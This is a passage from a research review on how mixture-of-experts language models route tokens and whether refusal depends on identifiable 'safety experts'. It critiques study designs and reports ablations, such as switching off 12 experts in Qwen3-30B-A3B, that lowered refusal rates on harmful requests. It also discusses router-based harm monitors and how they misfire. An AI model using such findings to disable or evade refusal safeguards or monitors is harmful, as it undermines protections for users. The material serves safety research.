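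A check on ordinary web text, which has no multiple-choice ending, also weakens the case for a fixed committee. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 passages in ten languages through DeepSeek-V2-Lite and again found committees of one to four experts, but the members were mostly different. Among the 14 layers with results for both datasets, the two committees share one member in eight layers and none in six. Chance would produce about one shared member in total, so a few experts still seem to recur across very different text.

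Those experts may matter for answering questions. When Wang, Xu and colleagues switched off the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time, accuracy fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3% in the three layers they highlight. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically test the effect of switching off experts outside the committee that are used as heavily, so the drop may not be specific to the committee.

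### Experts as task specialists

Herbst and colleagues think that each expert performs a task much narrower than a domain, though it may work mostly in one domain, and that the debate over whether experts specialize in domains or tokens misses this. For example, expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE is most active inside LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, where it promotes closing brackets. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts, and another in OLMoE completes the rules of role-playing games.

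Their first evidence comes from neurons in 12 models, some dense and some MoE. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from only a few neurons at a time. In MoE models a single neuron was often enough, while dense models usually needed more. The comparison somewhat favors the MoE models, because the classifier for an expert saw only tokens that the router had already sent there, so some of the sorting was already done.

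They then labelled whole experts in 14 layers of three models: OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The procedure had three steps:

- For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it made the largest change to a token's hidden state.
- A language model read these passages, along with the words the expert promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence label.
- A second language model used the label to judge 10 new passages in which the expert was highly active and 10 in which other experts were.

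Most experts scored an F1 above 0.8. Scores were highest in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses the smallest fraction of its experts per token.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict behaviour on new sentences. They picked 30 random experts from three layers of OLMoE and generated 20 sentences for each from its label alone. Each sentence contained a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the target word, and often the top one.

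The top-one results are more informative because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router passed over the expert 80% of the time, less than the 87.5% expected if it used all experts evenly.

Herbst and colleagues also compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer, after grouping the vocabulary into from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. In late layers, experts looked far more specialized on the narrow clusters than on the broad ones. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialize in tasks rather than domains. I find this less decisive than they do, because splitting broad clusters into finer ones can never reduce this kind of difference and normally increases it. The sharp rise in specialization towards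 the late layers is better evidence, because it appears even when the set of clusters stays the same.

### Many unrelated features per expert

Lasy and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about how well one description fits an expert. For each expert they took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one coherent subject should have all its features in one cluster. Twenty features assigned at random to 50 equal clusters would land in 16.6 of them on average:

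$$50 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The actual averages were 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from limited to a single subject, which supports the hypothesis that each expert serves several unrelated purposes.

Both reference points are rough. With 50 clusters, anatomy and diseases could easily fall into separate ones, so even an expert that does specialize in medicine might score well above 1. If the clusters are unequal in size, the chance figure would be below 16.6, and the experts would look less coherent than the comparison suggests.

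An expert might also specialize in a task that spans several subjects. An expert that closes brackets, for example, would do so in formulas, program code and citations, so the features that predict its use could fall into three clusters even though it performs one task. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the similar processing they need. The cluster count is therefore good evidence against experts that specialize by subject, but much weaker evidence against experts that specialize by task.

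Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, turns the features into a description of when the router selects an expert. It uses 45 features per expert and shows the language model passages where a feature is active and the expert runs, alongside passages where the feature is active but the expert doesn't run. The descriptions scored an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, against 0.30 for a list of each expert's most frequent tokens. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. The reported gain over token lists on gpt-oss-20b was 57% in the version presented at ICML 2026 and is about 65% in the later version.

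### Why 0.8 and 0.49 are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude that Herbst and colleagues' labels, with most scores above 0.8, are far better than RouterInterp's at 0.49. But F1 depends heavily on how many of the test passages are positive. A guesser that answers "yes" to everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of positives, $p$, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

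Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative passages, so this guesser would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages to match how often an expert runs, so the guesser would score 0.26 on their test.

The effect is large enough to account for much of the difference. In one configuration on gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's descriptions had a recall of 64% and a precision of 47%. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, this means they flagged about 10 positives and 11 negatives. If the same error rates applied to 10 positives and 10 negatives, F1 would be about 0.72.

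The tests also differ in difficulty. Herbst and colleagues took their positive passages from those where the expert had the most influence, and their judge accepted a rough fit. Lasy and colleagues included ordinary passages in which the expert ran, and they required a match to a specific pattern in context.

When Lasy and colleagues ran the earlier labelling method through their own test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where even the token lists scored higher. The labels for 19% of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero. A label based on an expert's 20 most influential passages can describe those passages accurately and still miss most of the other text the expert processes. RouterInterp's test is closer to the auditor's problem, because a routing log shows every selection and most selections are not among the most influential. Even with RouterInterp's best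 descriptions, about half of the flagged passages are wrong at these proportions.

### Domains inside mixed experts

If experts serve several purposes, the division by domain could still exist at a finer level. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for it in the neurons of six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scored each neuron by how much it contributes to the layer's output on text from a given domain:

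$$I = \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t a_t)^2} \; \|w\|$$

Here $p_t$ is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert on token $t$ (zero if the expert doesn't run), $a_t$ is the neuron's activation, and $\|w\|$ is the size of the vector through which the neuron writes to the output. A neuron scores high if it is strongly active, its expert gets a lot of weight, and its output vector is large.

One study selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for nine kinds of text, including chat, code, maths, medicine and Chinese. Two separate samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% by chance. So the models organize their computation by domain to a considerable extent.

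The selected neurons also cluster in particular experts, although those experts contain neurons for other domains too. On average, 13% to 23% of experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons selected for only one domain, and these experts together contained 66% to 83% of such neurons. The router sent these experts a larger share of tokens from their own domain. The difference ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE to 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and was 14 in OLMoE.

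Some of this link arises because the score includes the routing weight. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the median correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing preferences fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but it stayed positive in every model. A routing log seems to show the division between experts less clearly than their neurons do, and the log doesn't record the neurons.

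Format matters almost as much as subject. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form text in the same category, such as medicine. The two formats shared only 35% of their selected neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts therefore need to share a format as well as a topic.

The organization of experts changed a good deal during pre-training, even in stretches where routing was stable. The training step that first teaches a model to answer as an assistant still changed the ranking of neurons. The correlation between the rankings before and after that step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model. Later preference training barely changed the ranking. These results make it less likely that safety training builds a separate set of experts from scratch. However, the measurements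 come from ordinary text, so they could have missed a change confined to harmful requests.

### Who wrote the text

Wang and colleagues found that routing can also depend on a text's author. They ran solutions to 30 maths competition problems, written by 60 language models, through three MoE models. For each text, they listed experts from the busiest down until they covered 80% of the routing, then compared the lists by Jaccard similarity.

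Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Repeated solutions to one problem by one model overlapped much more. An overlap of 60% is still substantial (two lists of 16 experts would have 12 in common), but which model wrote a solution evidently affected routing about as much as which problem it solved.

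All of these texts are competition maths, so the result doesn't rule out differences between broad domains. Wang and colleagues did find such differences when they compared 100 web pages with 100 maths texts in five models. Pairs of texts from different datasets tended to have less similar hidden states, and so less similar expert use, than pairs from the same dataset. Domain differences in routing seem to be visible between large, distinct collections of text but much harder to see between individual answers.

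Shuffling or reversing the tokens of web pages lowered the routers' confidence, measured as their highest routing probability. A detector that relies on router confidence might therefore react to unusual text instead of harmful content.

### Prompts that look alike until the model answers

In the Ling-mini comparison by Wang and colleagues, prompts with nearly identical routing sometimes led to answers with very different routing. The prompts in each pair probably shared most of their words, which would explain their similar prefill counts. Changing a single word can alter the whole answer while adding only a few entries to the prefill log, which can be easy to miss in a total over all tokens.

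More puzzlingly, two unrelated prompts used nearly the same experts in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b. One was a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and the other was a 2,500-token passage about the history of Wimbledon. To check how general this was, Wang and colleagues found the 12 most-used experts on one hand-written paragraph and removed the other 20 from the last two layers. Prediction error on prompts from four topics rose by less than 10%.

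Once the model started to answer, its expert use on the exam question diverged from that on the Wimbledon passage. Removing the 20 experts, which had looked dispensable during prefill, now raised the error substantially.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is gpt-oss-20b beginning its responses with the same few tokens. Late layers prepare the next output, so their hidden states would become alike whatever the prompt. In support of this, the effect weakened when they removed the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, and they saw no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first.

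Late-layer prefill entries are therefore a poor place to look for the content of a request when auditing gpt-oss-20b. Earlier layers should be more useful, as should the late layers once the model has begun its answer. For the same reason, a study that finds no routing difference between two kinds of prompt may have looked at the wrong layers or stopped recording too early.

### What fits together and what does not

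Much of the disagreement about domains arises because studies measure different shares. Suppose that 5% of a model's text is medical, and that an expert handles 12.5% of all tokens but 25% of medical ones. Researchers comparing domains would correctly find that medical text uses this expert twice as much as average. Others who looked at the expert's workload would find that only 10% of its tokens are medical and call it a generalist, which is also correct. If an auditor sees this expert in the log, the chance that the token is medical rises from 5% to 10%, which is useful only in combination with many other entries.

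The standing committee and domain-enriched neuron findings probably conflict because the two studies measured different token positions. Both studies include OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but CommitteeAudit recorded routing at the end of exam questions, while the other study summed contributions over whole documents. Running CommitteeAudit on every token would test this explanation and take little compute.

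Researchers have not settled whether one description can capture an expert. Herbst and colleagues have shown that many experts have a recognizable function when they are most influential, but Lasy and colleagues have shown that this function explains only some of the tokens the router sends them. Neither group has tested whether the remaining tokens need similar processing. If they do, an expert that receives tokens from scattered topics could still have a single task.

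Whether experts specialize by task or by topic matters most for safety in the case of refusal, which is closer to a task. If late-layer experts are task specialists, one of them might specialize in the stock phrases that open a refusal, just as one OLMoE expert specializes in closing brackets. A log of routing during generation could then show when the model starts to refuse, as long as that expert is rarely used for anything else.

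## How routing differs on harmful and refused requests

An expert that specialized in refusals would run more often when a model refuses than when it answers. Researchers usually look for such experts by running the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones and comparing how often the router selects each expert. The results are hard to interpret because the two sets usually also differ in topic and wording, and because a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful prompts.

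### The basic measurement

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson count how often an expert $e$ gets the highest router score in its layer, then subtract:

$$f_e(D) = \frac{1}{|T(D)|}\sum_{t \in T(D)} \mathbb{1}\left[e \text{ ranks first on } t\right], \qquad d_e = f_e(\text{harmful}) - f_e(\text{benign})$$

$T(D)$ is the set of tokens they count, which are the last five of each prompt in $D$. They used 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. If an expert ranks first on 12% of the tokens from harmful prompts and 4% of those from benign prompts, the difference is 8 percentage points. Other researchers count every selected expert, not just the top-ranked one, or count every token in the prompt.

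Subtracting use on benign requests matters because some experts are heavily used on almost any text. *SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) labels experts as detectors of harmful content if they are among the most used on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). It does not exclude experts that are used just as much on benign requests. Its plots show similar expert use for benign and plain harmful requests, so some of these "detectors" may just be heavily used on all kinds of text.

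Comparing harmful prompts with benign prompts on a different topic is nearly as bad as using no benign baseline at all. In a hypothetical example, an expert handles 30% of the tokens in harmful prompts about weapons, 28% in matched benign prompts about weapons, and 5% in prompts about cooking. A researcher who compares the harmful prompts with the cooking prompts finds a difference of 25 points and may well conclude that the expert specializes in safety. The difference from the matched weapons prompts is only 2 points, so the other 23 come from the topic. A monitor based on this expert would flag a question about a museum's cannons almost as readily as one about building a bomb.

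Differences in topic can also hide an effect of intent. If only half of the harmful prompts were about weapons, and the expert handled 30% of the tokens in those and 5% in the rest, its average share on harmful prompts would be 17.5%. If the benign prompts were all about weapons and its share on them was 28%, the expert would appear to be used less on harmful prompts, by 10.5 points, although among weapons prompts its share is 2 points higher on the harmful ones.

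A matched difference of 2 points could also be noise. Even if intent had no effect on gpt-oss-20b's routing, testing all 768 experts at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 38 false positives.

### Mixtral on 20 prompts, then on 1,000

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared 10 benign and 10 harmful prompts on Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct. The study gives each of the model's 256 experts two scores. The activation score is the expert's share of all selections in its layer. The gradient score measures how strongly the model's prediction error, $\mathcal{L}$, depends on the expert's row of the router matrix $P$, which has $d$ numbers:

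$$G_e = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_{e,j}}\right|$$

An expert that the router picks constantly can still have a low gradient score if small changes to its routing would barely affect the predictions. A high score doesn't mean that the expert matters for refusal, because the score is based on the error in predicting text.

Benign and harmful prompts looked similar on both scores. It took 151 experts to cover 80% of the activation score on the average benign prompt and 154 on the average harmful one. Gradient scores were much more concentrated, with 52 experts for benign prompts and 58 for harmful ones. Siddiky also sorted the experts by the gap between their average scores in the two groups:

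| Score | Shared | Leaning benign | Leaning harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 216 | 22 | 18 |
| Gradient | 245 | 6 | 5 |

For activation, an expert counted as leaning toward harmful or benign prompts if its average differed by at least 0.05 between the two groups. That gap is fairly large, since an even split would give each of a layer's eight experts a share of 0.125. But Siddiky chose the thresholds after inspecting the scores, and with 10 prompts per group, a few unusual prompts could shift an average that far. Shuffling the "harmful" and "benign" labels among the 20 prompts many times would show how often 40 experts pass the threshold by chance.

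Activation was most concentrated in layers 8 to 15, while gradient scores rose sharply towards the last layer. Of the ten experts with the highest activation scores on benign prompts, three were also in the top ten on harmful prompts. By gradient score, the two lists shared eight experts, nearly all in the last few layers, so the experts whose routing matters most for prediction are largely the same for both kinds of prompt. Siddiky concludes that safety-relevant routing in Mixtral is "subtle, depth-dependent, and distributed".

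In *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) repeated the activation analysis with 500 prompts of each kind and five models, and one of the earlier differences changed direction. In the smaller study, Mixtral had spread harmful prompts over slightly more experts per layer than benign ones (an effective number of 6.87 against 6.74, where 8 would mean perfectly even use). In the larger study, it spread them over slightly fewer (about 7.12 against 7.20). Differences of this size depend on which prompts a researcher uses.

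To compare overall expert use, Siddiky and colleagues computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between expert usage on benign and harmful prompts ranged from 0.0074 to 0.0408 bits across the five models. For comparison, changing a 50/50 split between two experts to 60/40 gives a divergence of 0.0073 bits, and changing a 50/50 split to 73/27 gives 0.041. Four to seven of the ten most used experts were the same for benign and harmful prompts.

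Overall expert use was more concentrated for harmful prompts than for benign ones in all five models. This could be a sign of specialized safety processing, but it could also result from how the prompts were worded. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of short harmful instructions that often have stock openings such as "Give step-by-step instructions for how to", and the benign ones came from a different dataset, AEGIS 2.0. A set of 500 similarly worded prompts would probably activate a narrower range of experts even if all of them were harmless.

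### One prompt, refused and answered

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, made three comparisons that better separate topic, intent and refusal. The first used teacher forcing, in which a model processes a given text instead of writing its own. They gave the model the same harmful prompt with two prepared answers, one that refuses and one that complies, and recorded the routing over the answer tokens. As a control, they compared the routing on refusals of two different harmful prompts.

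To compare routing, they counted how many experts appeared in both lists of the eight most heavily weighted experts in each layer, and averaged that count over layers. They also computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the routing weights at each token, then averaged the results.

| Model | Experts shared: same prompt, refused and answered | Experts shared: different prompts, both refused | Divergence: same prompt | Divergence: different prompts |
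|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

Changing the answer from refusal to compliance altered the routing much less than changing the prompt did. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the router mainly follows the topic, and that refusal arises inside experts that would have processed the request anyway.

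I accept this as evidence against a wholesale switch to a different set of experts, but not against a few refusal experts. An average overlap of 7.92 out of 8 across gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers means about two of the 192 places on the lists differ, and two experts may be enough for a refusal mechanism. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 39 of 384 places differ. The lists also combine all the tokens of an answer, so an expert that ran only on the opening words of a refusal might never make the top eight. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that reports the same measurements, acknowledges that experts associated with a behaviour could still exist.

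The control is also a little puzzling. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, and routing depends partly on the current token, so refusals of different prompts should be routed fairly similarly. Perhaps the prepared answers restate the request. Two answers to the same prompt would then share many words, and some of the apparent effect of topic would come from wording.

This comparison also can't show whether routing responds to harmful intent. The refusal and the compliant answer both follow a harmful prompt, so any such effect would appear in both and cancel out.

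### Benign prompts with an instruction to refuse

For the second comparison, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed prefix designed to induce a refusal to each coding problem and Cherokee–English translation request. The control compared the prefixed coding problems with the prefixed translation requests.

| Comparison | Divergence | Experts shared, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, without and with the prefix | 0.010 | 7.04 |
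| Translation, without and with the prefix | 0.035 | 7.68 |
| Coding and translation, both with the prefix | 0.338 | 2.93 |

According to *RARE*, the comparisons with and without the prefix cover only the tokens of the original request, so they show how a model processes the same words after an instruction to refuse but don't cover the refusal that follows. The control is also weak because it compares a programming problem with a Cherokee–English translation request. These differ in language and format as well as topic, so almost any other change would look small by comparison.

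Other instructions can change routing on benign requests considerably. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave safety instructions to two MoE models that accept images as well as text. The router logits shifted even on safe requests, most of all in the middle and late layers when the instruction was to check the image. Qwen3-VL refused 56.5% of the safe requests under that instruction, compared with 6% or less when told to check the text or both. So the largest change in routing came with a large change in refusals. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their prefix made a model refuse, which makes the small routing shifts they found harder to interpret.

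### Harmful and benign prompts on the same topic

The third comparison comes closest to isolating intent. Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts by hand to make them benign while keeping the topic and sentence structure. They then compared these matched pairs with random pairs of harmful prompts and random pairs of benign ones:

| Pair | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompt and its benign rewrite | 0.101 |
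| Two random harmful prompts | 0.236 |
| Two random benign prompts | 0.228 |

Routing differs less within the matched pairs than between random harmful prompts, as expected if topic drives routing, but the matched-pair divergence of 0.101 is still 43% of the divergence between random harmful prompts. If intent accounted for all of the matched-pair divergence, routers would be quite sensitive to intent.

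Much of the routing divergence between harmful prompts and their benign rewrites probably doesn't come from harmfulness. One pair changes stealing someone's identity to getting a legal identity, and another changes turning a city into ruins to building a beautiful one. The replaced words would route differently even if neither prompt were harmful. Some pairs also change the topic, as when a question about sleeping with another man's wife becomes one about courting a girl. The divergence compares tokens at the same position, so an extra word in a rewrite misaligns the comparison from that point on.

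The matched comparison lacks a control with a harmless edit of the same size. A researcher could change "get a legal identity" to "get a new passport" and measure the divergence again. If harmless edits also gave about 0.10, the comparison would show no sign that intent affects routing. If they gave 0.03, most of the matched difference would need an explanation other than the size of the edit.

*RARE* also compares harmful requests with unmatched benign ones. The divergence was 0.522 for coding requests and 0.707 for translation requests, five and seven times the figure for matched pairs. A researcher who used either as the benign set would be measuring mostly topic, language and format. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.0074 to 0.0408 that Siddiky and colleagues report. *RARE* compares individual tokens, whereas Siddiky and colleagues compare averages over 500 prompts, in which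 many differences between single prompts cancel.

### Does the number of experts matter?

Marbut and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts rank first about equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, while a few show large differences. In Mixtral, the differences were spread across more experts. Marbut and colleagues summarize this spread with the entropy of the differences, which is low when a few experts account for most of the total difference. The safety guidelines in the table are a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message.

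| What they counted | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top expert only, no system prompt | 1.42 | 1.66 | 3.17 |
| All selected experts, no system prompt | 2.20 | 2.80 | 3.15 |
| Top expert only, safety guidelines | 1.46 | 2.40 | 3.30 |
| All selected experts, safety guidelines | 1.97 | 3.15 | 3.15 |

Much of the concentration disappears when the count includes every expert that ran. Entropy, averaged over the paper's three system-prompt settings, rises by 38% in gpt-oss-20b and 44% in OLMoE but hardly changes in Mixtral. With safety guidelines in the system prompt, OLMoE and Mixtral end up with equal entropy.

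The reason is probably that the top expert in gpt-oss-20b is only slightly ahead of the others. It has on average only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so a small difference in weight can decide which expert is counted as the top one, although the same four run either way.

The choice of tokens may also exaggerate the concentration. The chat format that Marbut and colleagues used for gpt-oss-20b ends every prompt with the same few template tokens, so the last five tokens are probably identical in all 400 prompts. On identical tokens, most experts would have similar counts for both sets however the model handles harmful requests. The remaining differences must come from context that attention carries forward.

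This removes differences in wording at the tokens they counted, but not the influence of topic. It also places the measurement just before the answer, where Wang and colleagues suggested that late layers prepare the first words of the response. Refusals begin differently from helpful answers, so some of the apparent safety experts may be responding to the coming refusal, or simply to its first word. Outside gpt-oss-20b, experts with large routing differences were no better than random ones for steering refusal.

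Marbut and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's differences are more diffuse because it has only eight large experts per layer, which have to be versatile. This is plausible, since each Mixtral expert handles a quarter of all tokens on average. The result isn't just an artefact of the total number of experts. Mixtral has 256, against 768 and 1,024 in the other two models, so it would have the lowest entropy of the three if the differences were spread evenly over all experts. But three models are too few to separate the effect of the number of experts from the effects of other differences, including the chat templates and Mixtral's possible origin as copies of one dense network.

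The five models that Siddiky and colleagues tested allow a rough check. For each model they found the share of experts needed to cover 90% of the routing, and subtracted the share for harmful prompts from the share for benign ones:

| Model | Experts per layer | Extra concentration on harmful prompts, percentage points | Top-10 experts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 1.95 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 2.22 | 7 |
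| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 6.94 | 6 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 7.32 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 3.52 | 7 |

The number of experts is evidently not all that matters. If it were, Qwen1.5-MoE should resemble DeepSeek-MoE and OLMoE, and Qwen3-30B-A3B should show the largest gap, but Qwen1.5-MoE is close to Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B falls in between. This doesn't refute the explanation based on the number of experts, because the measure isn't the same as the entropy of the differences. A proper test would train models on the same data with different numbers of experts.

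### Intent or topic

None of these comparisons shows that a router sends harmful requests to different experts because they are harmful. Topic and wording affect routing much more. In the one comparison with matched prompts, some difference in routing remains that intent might explain.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* that routing on harmful prompts drifts during fine-tuning, and that models with more drift give more harmful answers. But both drift and harmfulness increase as training goes on, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

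Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that routers respond to more than topic. They trained a linear probe on the router logits at the last prompt token to recognize unsafe requests. Some requests pair a harmless image with a harmless question that are harmful only together, so spotting a dangerous word or picture would not be enough. On Qwen3-VL, the probe missed 2% of these requests and wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe ones.

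The probe's success depends partly on which kinds of requests are in its training data. When Yang and colleagues left out these combined requests, it missed 32% of them, but when they left out requests with a harmful image and a harmless question, it missed 83% of those, up from 14.5%. A probe that detected harmful intent in general should transfer better. The safe and unsafe requests also aren't matched pairs, so the probe could be relying on differences in subject matter.

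The signal was spread across many experts. A probe that used the scores of eight randomly chosen experts per layer, out of 128, missed only 2.6% of the combined requests, although it flagged more of the safe requests. A probe on the final layer's hidden states did about as well as the one on all the router logits.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. In the toy case with a topic and an intent, intent shifted every score a little but rarely changed which expert ran. Many such shifts could support a good probe while leaving the lists of busiest experts almost unchanged. Current evidence therefore suggests that routers separate harmful intent from harmful topic weakly at best, and that the separation is more likely to appear in the scores than in the choice of experts. The detector that Lv and colleagues built uses expert loads and not scores, so it is especially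 important to test it on matched pairs, where topic can't explain its success.

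## What changes when experts are switched off, steered or retrained

Routing counts show which experts process a harmful request, but not which of those experts the refusal depends on. To find out, researchers change an expert and check whether the model still refuses.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, but only 70% after a researcher switches off five suspected safety experts. If refusals fall to 78% when the researcher instead switches off five other experts that are in the same layers and receive as many tokens, then any similar intervention would cause 12 percentage points of the 20-point drop. Only the other 8 points are specific to the suspected safety experts.

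Comparing experts with equal traffic matters because most experts are idle on any given token. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a small research model with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Blocking one expert that promotes words about time cut the probability of such words by a third on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. But each layer runs only about 12 experts per token, so the random expert would rarely have run even if it hadn't been blocked. Blocking an unrelated expert that runs often would have been a stricter comparison.

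Switching off one expert also affects the others. In the "apple" example, suppose a fifth-ranked expert has a router score of 0.49. Blocking the top expert before selection gives the fifth a weight of 0.156 and raises the second expert's weight from 0.276 to 0.428. Zeroing the top expert's output after selection removes 45% of the layer's expert weight. In both cases, later routers receive altered hidden states and may select different experts.

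In some layers, either kind of change has little effect. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment on OLMoE that removed active experts one after another, starting with the most heavily weighted. In the early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the prediction loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 8%. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, which lowers that probability by about 35%. Switching off suspected experts in OLMoE's early layers will therefore usually have little effect on prediction, however well they were chosen. These are averages over ordinary predictions, though, and could miss an effect on something as rare as a refusal.

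A badly damaged model also stops refusing, because it no longer produces sensible text, so the count of harmful answers should exclude gibberish. Researchers also need to choose the experts on one set of prompts and measure refusals on another, because some of the hundreds or thousands of candidates will look important on any small set by chance.

### The router's choice is not always the best one

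Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested whether replacement experts do a worse job than the ones the router picked. They used four models, including gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, and model-written maths solutions that they had verified as correct. At each token, they replaced the chosen experts in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn from the router's highest-scoring experts. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the solution's next token.

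For 79% of tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer, the choice of experts hardly mattered, because nearly every set gave the right token a probability above 90%. Yoon and colleagues call another 7% of tokens fragile, meaning that the alternative sets gave the right token a probability of 50% or less on average. On fragile tokens, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time. It gave the right token a probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best set. In the other three models, the gap between the router's set and the best set on fragile tokens ranged from 12 to 25 percentage points.

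The gap overstates how badly the router does. The best of 32 alternatives will usually beat any single choice, even if they differ only by chance. A random choice would come first 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. The router's choice came first less often than a random choice would, but it was in the top ten 37% of the time. So on fragile tokens the router's choice is slightly better than average but almost never the best available.

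Yoon and colleagues trace this to how routers learn. If $C$ is the prediction loss and $g_j$ is the router's score for expert $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial g_j} = \mathbb{1}[j \in S]\; s_j \, \nabla C \cdot \big(\text{FFN}_j(h) - \text{MoE}(h)\big)$$

where $\nabla C$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The first factor is zero for every expert outside the chosen set $S$, so the prediction loss never tells the router that an unselected expert would have done better. Load balancing can get neglected experts more use, but it depends on overall traffic, not on which expert would have helped with a particular token.

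To check that the router could choose better experts, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then solved slightly more competition maths problems. The researchers didn't test refusals. But if the first word of an answer to a borderline request is a fragile token, the logged experts may not be the ones best suited to deciding whether to refuse, and blocking one of them could even improve the answer.

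### Twelve experts out of 6,144

*SAFEx* reports the best-known evidence that refusal depends on a few experts. Lai and colleagues looked for "safety control" experts, which are heavily used on plain harmful requests but not on jailbroken versions of them. To make sure that the selection didn't depend on a few unusual prompts, they repeated the count on many random samples of harmful prompts and kept only experts that ranked among the most used in every sample. They then switched off the selected experts and measured how often each model refused harmful requests:

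| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Switching off 0.2% of the experts caused a striking drop of 22 points, but the table has no row for switching off random experts. Lai and colleagues did use random experts as a baseline in a separate test of the "detectors". This comparison is especially important here because the method selects heavily used experts, and switching those off should do more damage than switching off typical ones.

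A smaller experiment by Lai and colleagues partly fills the gap. When they skipped the stability step on Qwen3-30B-A3B, they got a different list of 15 experts, and switching those off lowered refusals by only 7 points. So the 12 stable experts seem to matter more than some others chosen for high use. However, the stability step draws all its samples from the same pool of prompts, so an expert that responds to a quirk of the whole pool, such as its phrasing, would pass every time.

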